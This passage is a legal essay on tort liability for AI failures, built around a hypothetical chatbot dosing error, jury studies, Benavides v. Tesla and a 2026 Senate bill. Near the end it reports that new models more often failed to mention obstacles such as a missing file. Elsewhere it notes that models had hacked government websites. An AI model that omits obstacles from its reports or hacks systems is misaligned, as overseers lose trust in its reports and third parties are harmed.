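Breach depends on the risk the defendant created, whatever injury followed. Abungu repeats Cardi's example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but both were equally negligent. The patient can therefore prove breach without showing that the developer should have predicted this particular dosing error. The patient must still point to a precaution that the developer should have taken, and knowing the mechanism may help identify one, such as the dosing detector.

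The date of the finding and who made it also matter. Choi thinks a reasonable AI developer has to know the commonly used techniques but does not have to adopt cutting-edge research, especially if it is not yet well established in practice. So a developer that did not act on a month-old preprint might lose the development risks defence in Europe without being negligent in America. The developer is in a much weaker position if the finding came from its own laboratory, because American courts consider what a defendant actually knew as well as what it should have known.

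To prove causation, the patient has to show that the injury would not have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care. It may be easy to prove that the chatbot's answer led to the overdose, but harder to prove that a missing safeguard would have stopped that answer. Experts who knew the mechanism could correct the fault in the same version of the model, run the same conversation, and see whether it gave the right dose. Because chatbots often choose partly at random among likely words, the experts might have to repeat the test many times and compare the error rates with and without the correction.

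The claim may fail if nobody can explain what went wrong. In *Muir v Glasgow Corporation* (1943), which Lord Reid discussed in *Hughes*, a man carrying an urn of hot tea let it slip for an unknown reason, and the tea scalded several children. The claim failed mainly because the manageress of the premises had no reason to expect danger. But Lord Romer added that nobody could decide whether she should have foreseen the risk without knowing what the risk had been. A developer could make the same argument about a wrong dose that nobody can reproduce. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would help the patient prove carelessness, though the patient would still have to prove causation.

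Knowledge of the mechanism could make the largest difference to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish the defendant. In California, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. A plaintiff would rarely meet that standard by showing that the developer knew chatbots make mistakes, but might well meet it by showing that the developer's own researchers named the two drugs in a report and the developer then decided to leave the fault in place. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. There was evidence that Ford knew from crash tests that the tank was vulnerable, and that it could have fixed the problem cheaply.

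Weil would allow punitive damages even without malice or recklessness, if the injury came from a system that also risked a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. Knowing the mechanism could then also help a court judge whether the fault behind a small injury could have caused a disaster.

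## Who can prevent a predicted failure, and how blame is divided

Even if researchers can predict the dosing error, somebody has to act on the prediction. The developer can block the chatbot's answers about the two drugs, and a doctor who has heard about the confusion can look up the dose, but a patient at home who hasn't heard about it can do neither.

The four positions differ partly because their defenders have different people in mind. Restrepo and colleagues write about lawyers, who can look up any case the chatbot cites. People who call the failure a design defect are thinking of a company that could have fixed it before the answer reached a screen. In any given case, much depends on who knows about the fault and whether the developer can fix it. For a physical injury in an American state that follows the Restatement, the likely results are:

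| | The developer can fix it in the design | People can only avoid it in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the developer knows the mechanism** | Design defect | Failure to warn |
| **The developer has published it** | Design defect, with damages reduced for the user's fault | Mainly the user's duty |

Suppose the developer's researchers find the dosing fault, but the developer neither adds an inexpensive filter for the two drugs nor tells anyone. The patient has a strong design claim, because the developer knew of the risk and didn't use a reasonable alternative design. The doctor may have been careless in another way, such as by prescribing an obviously excessive dose, but can't be blamed for ignoring a notice the developer never sent.

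If the developer tells doctors about the two drugs but still doesn't add the filter, the design remains defective, because a warning does not replace a safer design. But a doctor who reads the notice and prescribes without checking is careless too, so a jury would divide the blame between the developer and the doctor.

Suppose the chatbot is unreliable whenever a dose depends on a child's weight, and nobody knows how to fix this. Blocking all such answers would also block many correct ones. A doctor who knew about the problem could calculate each child's dose by hand. If the developer says nothing, an injured child's family can't propose a better design but has a good claim for failure to warn. If the developer clearly warns doctors, the learned intermediary doctrine will probably protect it, and most of the responsibility falls on a doctor who doesn't check. The developer could still be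 liable if the warning was inadequate or if the errors were so dangerous that it should have blocked those answers anyway.

Few failures can be prevented only by the user. If a doctor can recognise a dangerous question from its wording, software usually can too, so the developer could at least display a warning next to the answer.

### What counts as publishing

Doctors cannot act on a preprint that describes an internal signal, so the developer has disclosed the fault to them only once it has named the two drugs. A letter to hospitals naming the drugs would still not reach someone who uses the consumer version at home. The same finding can therefore leave the developer facing only a design claim in the doctor's case, but both a design claim and a failure-to-warn claim in the consumer's.

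Fabricated citations mostly belong in the bottom right of the table, if we set aside the separate rule against recovering purely financial losses. Lawyers know that citations may be fabricated and can check them, and Obeso and colleagues found that blocking fabrication in general also blocks many correct answers. But a company that sells a legal research tool and has its own database of cases could prevent invented cases by automatically checking that every cited case exists, though this check would miss real cases that the tool has misdescribed.

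### Hospitals and other deployers

A hospital that deploys the chatbot can switch off dosing answers, connect the chatbot to the hospital's own dosing table, or have a pharmacist check each answer about the two drugs. If the developer warned the hospital but the hospital told none of its doctors, a jury would probably put much of the blame on the hospital.

A patient could sue the hospital on two grounds. The first is that employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work, although many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, which complicates such claims. The second is that hospitals have their own duty to choose and supervise their medical staff carefully. A patient could argue that this duty also covers AI tools, but legal scholars writing in 2024 had found no reported decision on that argument.

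Deployers may also be held responsible for failures they did not expect. In the Law360 article *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, the consultant Monroy warns that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. He advises companies that deploy autonomous systems to document their risk controls.

A deployer that changes the model takes on more of the developer's role. Under Article 8(2) of the new European directive, a company counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market or into service. If a hospital's software vendor retrained the chatbot on its own records and the retraining caused the dosing confusion, the vendor could be liable as the manufacturer.

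### When the developer has released the weights

A model's weights are the numbers set by training. A developer that keeps them on its own servers can add a filter for every user overnight, and only that developer can monitor the model's internal state.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded. It can post a corrected version and a notice, but nobody has to install the update or read the notice. However, a hospital or vendor that runs its own copy can look inside the model and add its own detector, which it could not do with a closed model. Releasing the weights therefore gives deployers more power to prevent a predicted failure, and a court could reasonably expect more of them, at least if they have the expertise.

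In American law, section 10 of the product liability Restatement requires a maker to send a warning after a sale if a reasonable company would do so. The court considers whether the maker knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify the people who need the warning, whether they can act on it, and whether the risk justifies the burden of warning them. People can often download open weights anonymously, so the developer may be unable to write to them, but posting a notice on the download page takes very little effort. Section 11 generally doesn't require a recall unless the government orders one or the maker has chosen to begin one.

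The law is less clear in Europe, where the development risks defence depends partly on whether the developer can still supply updates and so keeps control of the product. A developer that posts corrected weights can arguably supply updates, although it cannot make anyone install them. No court has yet decided whether posting them amounts to control.

### Whether users catch the errors

Relying on users to catch a failure makes sense only if they catch it reasonably often. Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that people can't foresee harmful AI behaviour by instinct, because it differs from human behaviour in ways they don't expect. A doctor might expect a tired colleague to misremember a rarely used drug, but would not expect a colleague to know hundreds of doses perfectly and then swap two common ones. Rane concludes that responsibility should depend on how each party behaved given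 what it knew about the system's tendencies.

In a 2023 pilot study, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The radiologists had no AI results the first time. After that, they saw results that supposedly came from an AI program, 12 of which the researchers had made wrong. When the results wrongly showed a clear X-ray, the radiologists' rate of missed problems rose from 2.7% without AI to 33%. When the results wrongly showed a problem, their false alarm rate rose from 51% to 86%.

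The researchers also had the program draw a box around the area it flagged as suspicious, a simple kind of explanation. The rate of missed problems fell to about 21%, still nearly eight times the rate without AI. These figures are rough because only four of the X-rays had a problem that the program failed to report. The radiologists also knew that a mistake would not hurt a patient or lead to a lawsuit.

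A larger experiment found even less benefit from explanations. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Their accuracy without AI was 73%. Predictions from a deliberately biased model reduced it by about 11 percentage points. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model recovered only about two of those points, which could be due to chance.

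Both experiments used systems that read images, so the results may not carry over to chatbots. They also tested doctors' general vigilance rather than their response to a specific instruction like "check the maximum dose of these two drugs", which is much easier to follow.

Lawyers have had general warnings since 2023, yet courts still issued about five decisions a day on fabricated material between May and October 2026, judging by the totals from Charlotin and Vaquill. This shows that the warnings fail regularly, even when the check is simple and the penalty is public. The failure rate is unknown because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked its work properly.

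### How mock jurors judge the doctor

Bernstein and colleagues have also studied how people assign blame, in an experiment that *NEJM AI* published in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the main results. More than 1,300 members of the public considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether participants learned its error rate. In the brain-bleed case, the share who sided with the patient was:

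| What participants heard | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its "nothing found" results are wrong | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed and the radiologist did not | Nearly 75% |

Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is perfect, and that learning its error rate makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who disagrees with the AI. His results suggest that better knowledge of AI failures can help the user. A doctor who knows the error rate has more reason to check, but a jury that knows it may be more forgiving of the doctor's mistakes. A doctor facing a lawsuit may therefore want the developer's error data as much as the patient does.

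The earlier experiment with about 2,000 people is closer to the dosing example. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked them to judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer with advice from an AI system on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The researchers varied whether the AI recommended standard treatment and whether the doctor accepted its advice. Participants generally thought it reasonable to follow either the standard of care or the AI. If real jurors agree, they may be lenient towards a doctor who trusted the chatbot's wrong dose, although at trial they would also hear experts explain what a competent doctor does.

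Blame also depends on how the doctor uses the AI. In a 2026 follow-up in *Nature Health* by Bernstein's team, the AI found an abnormality that the radiologist missed. Nearly 75% of mock jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% after two readings, though the patient suffered the same injury in both cases. A second reading may not help the radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

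None of these experiments varied what the developer knew, and participants never read that the doctor had received a warning about a particular fault. The results show how people judge the user, but not how people would divide blame between a user and a developer that had predicted the failure.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, worry that explaining an algorithm's decisions could draw blame away from its developers. They base their argument on earlier research and report no new experiment. They discuss systems that give reasons after making a decision, such as a hiring program that lists what counted against an applicant. People assign blame in response to the reasons behind an action, so they may start to blame a system that appears to have reasons. They may also blame the applicant, who seems to have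 been told how to get a better result but often has no real control over it. Lima and colleagues think developers could exploit both reactions.

The developer's researchers produce interpretability findings, and the user may never see them. But if an expert testifies in court that the chatbot "confused" two drugs because of an internal signal, the error may sound like the chatbot's own rather than the developer's. California no longer lets defendants argue that the AI acted autonomously, but jurors could still interpret the evidence that way.

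### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the blame between the user and the maker of an automated system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. While he was bent down looking for his dropped phone, the car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

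McGee settled, and the case against Tesla went to trial in a Miami federal court. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the main criticisms of the design were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not built for and did too little to make sure they were paying attention. The plaintiffs also said the car should have braked for the parked SUV and that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

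In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the driver, McGee, was the sole cause of the crash, and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been watching the road. Tesla also said that it had given clear warnings, which he neither read nor followed, and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the accident.

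In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

The jury put two thirds of the blame on the driver but rejected the argument that his recklessness left Tesla with none. Rane is therefore only partly right that the jury found Tesla's attempt to shift the blame unconvincing. The result matches the bottom-left part of the table because the danger of inattentive drivers was well known, the plaintiffs offered design changes that might have reduced it, and the jury held both the user and the maker responsible.

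In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages Tesla owes, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

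In *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and several other trade groups argue that a reasonably safe product doesn't become unsafe because the most reckless customers misuse it. They also say that cars designed to brake for objects outside their lane would brake for dangers that aren't there and risk being hit from behind. These objections would apply to AI developers too. False alarms from a dosing detector pose the same problem as needless braking, and the objection is fair if the numbers support it. But the brief also cites a news article about why most consumers ignore warning labels. If they do, that is a good reason to prefer a safer design whenever one is available.

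McGee's conduct was also far worse than that of a doctor who trusts a plausible dose from a chatbot. McGee could tell that he wasn't watching the road, while nothing about the chatbot's answer looks wrong to the doctor. The jury gave Tesla a third of the blame despite McGee's recklessness, so a jury might well give a chatbot's developer more.

### Shares of blame and duties of care

Comparative fault, the division of responsibility among several parties by percentage, works differently for an injured bystander and an injured user. Benavides Leon and Angulo had done nothing wrong, so their conduct did not reduce their damages. Under the judgment, Tesla owes only a third of their compensatory damages because Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, and the jury could assign a share to McGee even though he was no longer part of the case.

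If McGee himself had been hurt and had sued Tesla, he would have collected nothing in most states, because most bar a plaintiff who bears more than half of the blame, according to Marquette Law School. A minority of states, including California, would have reduced his damages by 67% instead. Drivers have been the victims in most fatal Autopilot crashes. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in the first trial over such a crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on Tesla.

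In the medical chatbot example, a patient whose doctor relied on the chatbot is like the couple by the roadside, while someone who took a dose at home on the chatbot's advice is like the driver, though usually far more sympathetic. If damages are $1 million and a jury finds the home user 20% at fault for ignoring a clear warning on the screen, the developer pays $800,000. If the jury finds the user 60% at fault, the developer pays $400,000 in California and nothing in most states.

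The percentages must add up to 100, so one party's share can grow only if another's shrinks. Duties have no such limit. Imagine three patients of the same hospital, each with a $1 million injury from the dosing error:

- The first is injured in October, when neither the developer nor the doctor could reasonably have known about the fault. Neither was negligent, and the patient may recover nothing.
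- The second is injured in March, after the developer has found the fault and kept quiet. The doctor had no reason to suspect the answer, so the developer pays the full $1 million.
- The third is injured in April, after the developer has told doctors about the two drugs but still hasn't fixed the fault. The doctor ignored the notice. A jury might put 60% of the blame on the doctor and 40% on the developer.

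Between March and April, the developer's share of the blame fell from 100% to 40%, but its duty to fix the fault stayed the same. The doctor's duty grew because the doctor now knew which drugs to check. Between October and March, the developer's duty grew and the doctor's did not change. So if a court assigns more blame to a user who ignored a published finding, that does not mean the duty has shifted away from the developer.

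How much the April patient collects from the developer varies by jurisdiction. Under a rule like Florida's, the patient collects $400,000. In California, the developer could have to pay all of the medical bills and lost wages, but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. Under the new European directive, the patient would collect the full $1 million.

### The September 2026 Senate proposal

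On 29 September 2026, US Senator Josh Hawley announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. AI companies had recently disclosed that their models had hacked government websites and other firms.

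On 1 October, Roll Call described the bill as upcoming, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had already introduced it. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley said that if a recklessly made AI product shuts down a bank or crashes a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that state tort law could already hold AI companies to account, but encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

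Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were considering a separate idea that concerns developers alone. It would let the commerce secretary ask them for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The senators call this a "duty of care", but a duty to satisfy a government official would not by itself let an injured patient sue.

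Hawley's proposal deals with hacking, so it would probably not cover the dosing error. Its "users" are mainly those who set an agent to work, many of whom would count as deployers here. Still, it treats responsibility much as the *Benavides* jury did, since a reckless maker remains responsible even when the user was also reckless.

The word "reckless" could make a large difference, however, because recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. A company can be negligent for failing to look for a fault, but a company that never suspected the fault is hard to call reckless. Under that standard, an internal report identifying the fault could be decisive evidence.

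## Whether liability for known failures discourages looking for them

If a patient has to prove that a developer was reckless, the best evidence may be a report in which the developer's own researchers name the two drugs. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise the researchers to study other topics. That would seriously undermine any attempt to base legal duties on what happens inside a model, because only the developer can examine the inside of a closed commercial model.

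Rane calls a version of this problem the foreseeability paradox. Users can't foresee harmful AI behaviour by instinct, while developers, who could foresee much of it through testing, have little incentive to test or to publish what they find. Rane gives the example of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, which Rane attributes to software that did not account for jaywalking. Nobody crossing a road would expect a driver to be unaware of jaywalking, but the company's own tests could have revealed the problem.

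Rane's remedy is for courts and regulators to start from three presumptions:

- People will credit an AI system with a human-like understanding that it doesn't have.
- AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour.
- Nobody should use AI where its decisions could seriously harm people.

A developer could rebut these by publishing detailed studies of how its model behaves and fails, and by having independent testers try it on a representative sample of real uses. The developer would also have to let trusted outsiders check the data and code, and accept a new review whenever someone wanted to use the model for a different purpose.

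Under this scheme, the developer of the medical chatbot would have to publish independently checked tests on realistic dosing questions before anyone relied on its doses. Those tests would probably expose the confusion between the two drugs. A developer that skipped them would go to trial with the presumptions against it, so staying ignorant of the failure would raise its risk of having to pay damages.

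But Rane also expects a developer that discloses a danger to bear less responsibility for it, because other people can then foresee the harm. This reasoning works for failure-to-warn claims but much less well for design defects, which a warning does not excuse. A developer that published the dosing fault without fixing it would mainly have given the patient's lawyer evidence to use against the developer.

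### What a developer gains by not knowing

Economists have studied this problem in other industries. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) models a company that can pay to learn how dangerous its activity is before deciding how much to spend on precautions. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) sets out Shavell's results and extends them to companies that can buy insurance.

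To illustrate the model with invented figures, suppose a new chatbot has a one in ten chance of having a hidden fault that would cause $10 million in injuries. A study costing $300,000 would show for certain whether the fault exists, and a repair would cost $2 million. Without the study, the expected loss is $1 million, so a $2 million repair would not be worth making just in case.

With the study, the developer spends $300,000 and has a one in ten chance of needing the $2 million repair, which adds $200,000 on average. Looking for the fault therefore costs $500,000 and prevents $1 million in expected injuries. Whether the developer looks depends on the liability rule:

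| What the developer answers for | Expected cost of not looking | Expected cost of looking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm it causes (strict liability) | $1 million | $0.5 million | Look |
| Carelessness, judged by what it knew | Nothing | $0.5 million | Don't look |
| Carelessness, judged by what it should have found out | $1 million | $0.5 million | Look |

If courts judge a developer by what it knew, it has an incentive not to look for faults. A developer that hasn't studied its system for a fault has no good reason to pay for a repair, so a court would not call it careless for failing to make one. Even a free study would leave the developer worse off, because it might find the fault and then have to fix it.

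This rule doesn't always discourage research. If the chance of a fault were 30%, the expected loss would be $3 million, and even an uninformed developer would have to pay for the $2 million repair. A study would save it money, because the study and any repair would cost $900,000 on average. Ignorance benefits a developer when a danger seems too unlikely to justify a precaution, as a hidden fault in a well-tested model would.

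A developer that hasn't looked for failures can insure against the average risk, but looking may reveal an expensive problem. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company that dislikes uncertainty may therefore choose not to look, even under strict liability. Insurers could prevent this by refunding the cost of extra precautions to companies that investigate and find they need them.

Liability can also distort how much a seller tests when it can try to keep the results secret. *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, by Lee, considers harm that nobody could have known about until it had injured some customers. If the seller must compensate them anyway, it has a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can withdraw or fix a harmful product before the public notices, and a reason to test too little, in case a whistle-blower leaks a bad result. Lee finds that immunity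 for unknowable harm can remove both distortions, which is an argument for something like Europe's development risks defence.

### How jurors treat a company that weighed the risk

In these models, courts apply the rules correctly, but jurors may hold the research itself against a company. Viscusi tested this in *Corporate risk analysis* (*Stanford Law Review*, 2000) with 489 people eligible for jury service. They read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing a car's electrical system for $40 million, or $400 a car. The company made the change only after a fatal accident, and a court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants read standard jury instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much.

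Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its decision. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, gives the results along with those of a follow-up with 206 people:

| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis, because it thought any risk was insignificant | 85% | $1 million |
| Compared costs and benefits, valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
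| Compared costs and benefits, valuing a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Follow-up: an engineer did an analysis, which the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
| Follow-up: the company explained that similar analyses had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

The federal road-safety agency used the $3 million figure at the time. At that value, ten lives came to $30 million, less than the cost of the change, so the company's decision was defensible by the government's own method. The company still received the largest penalty. Viscusi suspects that jurors treated the $3 million as a figure they had to exceed.

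In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepted these findings for the sake of argument but questioned Viscusi's explanation, which was hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. MacCoun pointed out that every participant knew the outcome, so hindsight could not explain the differences between the groups. Jurors may instead think it is wrong to weigh lives against money. He also warned that such experiments can show that a bias exists but not how large it would be in a real trial.

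The experiment supports deliberate ignorance less than it seems to. Most participants wanted to punish the company even when it had done no analysis. In every version, the company had left the danger in place, so the experiment didn't test how participants would treat a company that found a fault and fixed it. A developer that discovered the dosing error and added a cheap filter would face little risk of punishment from these jurors. The risk is greater for a developer that finds a fault it can't fix cheaply and decides to keep selling the product.

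Carmakers have faced this problem in court. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over a car fire that burned six people. An internal memo had put the benefit of preventing deaths in such fires at $2.20 per new car, and the plaintiffs said moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. Viscusi thinks GM's analysis was wrong because it valued a life far too low, but he also thinks companies learned from verdicts like this one to stop doing such analyses.

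GM later told its staff to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety" in reports. Its officials classed a faulty ignition switch as a matter of customer convenience. GM had estimated the cost of a recall by 2007 but did not begin one until 2014, after at least 13 deaths. Viscusi suspects that fear of lawsuits helped create this culture, though he concedes that nobody has established the link. Delaying was also a poor way to save money, since the recalls cost GM $4.1 billion.

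Viscusi proposes a safe harbour for companies that analyse risks by the methods federal regulators use. A company could use its analysis to show that a safety feature wasn't worth the cost, but the injured person could not introduce the analysis separately. Extending this protection to all interpretability findings would be a mistake, because in the dosing case it could take away the patient's best evidence that the developer knew about the fault and could have fixed it.

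### What a maker has to find out

American courts usually judge a manufacturer by what it should have found out as well as by what it knew. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a man who had worked with asbestos insulation since 1936 sued its manufacturers. The Fifth Circuit held the companies to the knowledge of experts in their field. The companies had to keep up with scientific discoveries and test their products, and greater danger required more research. The evidence suggested that none of them had ever tested their products' effects on the workers who used them.

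Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, a court treats a company as knowing whatever it would have learned from reasonable research. This rule should be enough for the dosing error, which a few thousand routine test questions would probably reveal. A developer would gain nothing by skipping those tests, provided the patient could show that they would have caught the fault in time.

Constructive knowledge helps much less when only new interpretability research could find the fault. If finding it would have taken months of experimental work on the model's internals, a developer that never did the work was probably not negligent, since Choi's standard does not require cutting-edge research. But a developer that did find the fault this way has to act on it.

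For the research most likely to predict failures that ordinary tests miss, American negligence law comes close to judging developers by what they actually knew, so it discourages that research the most. Strict liability would avoid this disincentive, and Europe's objective test of scientific knowledge reduces it. Developers also have commercial reasons to study their models, since understanding errors better can help them improve the product.

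### Choosing not to know

A company that suspects a fault may avoid confirming it. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and courts can treat it like actual knowledge. The US Supreme Court gave the usual test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about a deep fryer. The defendant must have believed there was a high probability that a fact was true, and must have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a competitor's fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

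The doctrine of wilful blindness deters companies from stopping an investigation more than it encourages them to start one. If early results suggest that the chatbot is confusing two drugs, and a manager cancels the project so that nobody will have to write the finding down, that would fit the test well. Wilful blindness could matter most for punitive damages, where constructive knowledge is usually not enough. But a developer that never began the research, and had no particular reason to suspect a fault, would not be wilfully blind.

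### Repairs after an accident

A developer might also worry that fixing a fault will look like an admission. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence excludes evidence of repairs made after an injury if the plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The plaintiff can still use the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that the repair was feasible if the developer denies it.

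If a chatbot injured a patient in October and the developer added a filter the following April, the patient normally could not use the filter to prove a defect in federal court. A patient injured that May could, because the developer added the filter before that injury.

The protection has two gaps that matter for AI. Several federal courts have held that the rule covers repairs but not the investigations that led to them, so the research report could be admitted as evidence even if the filter could not. California, where most of the private suits against OpenAI are, does not apply its version of the rule to strict product liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court allowed evidence that the maker had switched a gearbox part from aluminium to iron after the plaintiff's accident. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would refuse to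 improve its product, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep such evidence from a jury.

### Whether a system card is a warning or a confession

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish system cards or similar documents that describe a model's test results and known weaknesses at release. Some also publish reports on the risks their models pose. Rane's claim that these companies do not publish any tests of how their models could go wrong is therefore out of date.

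OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that its new models did worse than an earlier one in two tests of candour, more often failing to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI said that instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

Suppose a software vendor uses one of these models, without the Codex instructions, to update a hospital's dosing table. The model can't open one of the files and doesn't mention it, so an old dose stays in the table and injures a patient. The patient's lawyer could use OpenAI's announcement to show that the company knew about this kind of failure, since a company's own statements are generally admissible against it. The lawyer could also point to the Codex instructions as a feasible precaution.

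OpenAI could use the same announcement to argue that it had warned the vendor, which could have added similar instructions or checked that the update was complete. That argument would be reasonable against a technically skilled vendor that follows such releases, but it would fail against the patient, who had no reason to read the announcement and could not have acted on it. The chloroquine maker's product cards raised the same problem.

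A system card can serve both as a warning and as evidence that a failure was foreseeable. Any injured person can cite it to show what the developer knew, but it warns only those who read it and can act on it.

Publishing test results can also help a developer show that it took reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety records reduce responsible developers' legal exposure. It relies partly on research in the nuclear industry, where judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. It contrasts this with Japan before the Fukushima disaster, where other researchers found a pattern of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't show how an American jury would treat a system card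 that described the fault that injured someone.

### Whether lawsuits have changed what developers do

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, take the opposite view from Kierans and colleagues. They write that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation", because the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence that they foresaw the harm. They expect company lawyers to push for less candour. They also note that developers would likely argue in defence that they spoke openly about the dangers and worked to reduce them.

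The column is a forecast, and there seems to be no good evidence yet that litigation has changed what AI developers study or disclose. OpenAI published unflattering results on its new models while facing dozens of lawsuits, so the threat of liability has not silenced it. But published documents can't show which studies a company cancelled or which findings it left out.

GM's list of forbidden words became public only as an exhibit to its settlement with federal regulators. If an AI developer has given its researchers similar instructions, those instructions will probably also become public through an investigation or a lawsuit. The San Francisco cases could produce the first direct evidence if the plaintiffs obtain internal messages about which tests to run and how to describe the results.
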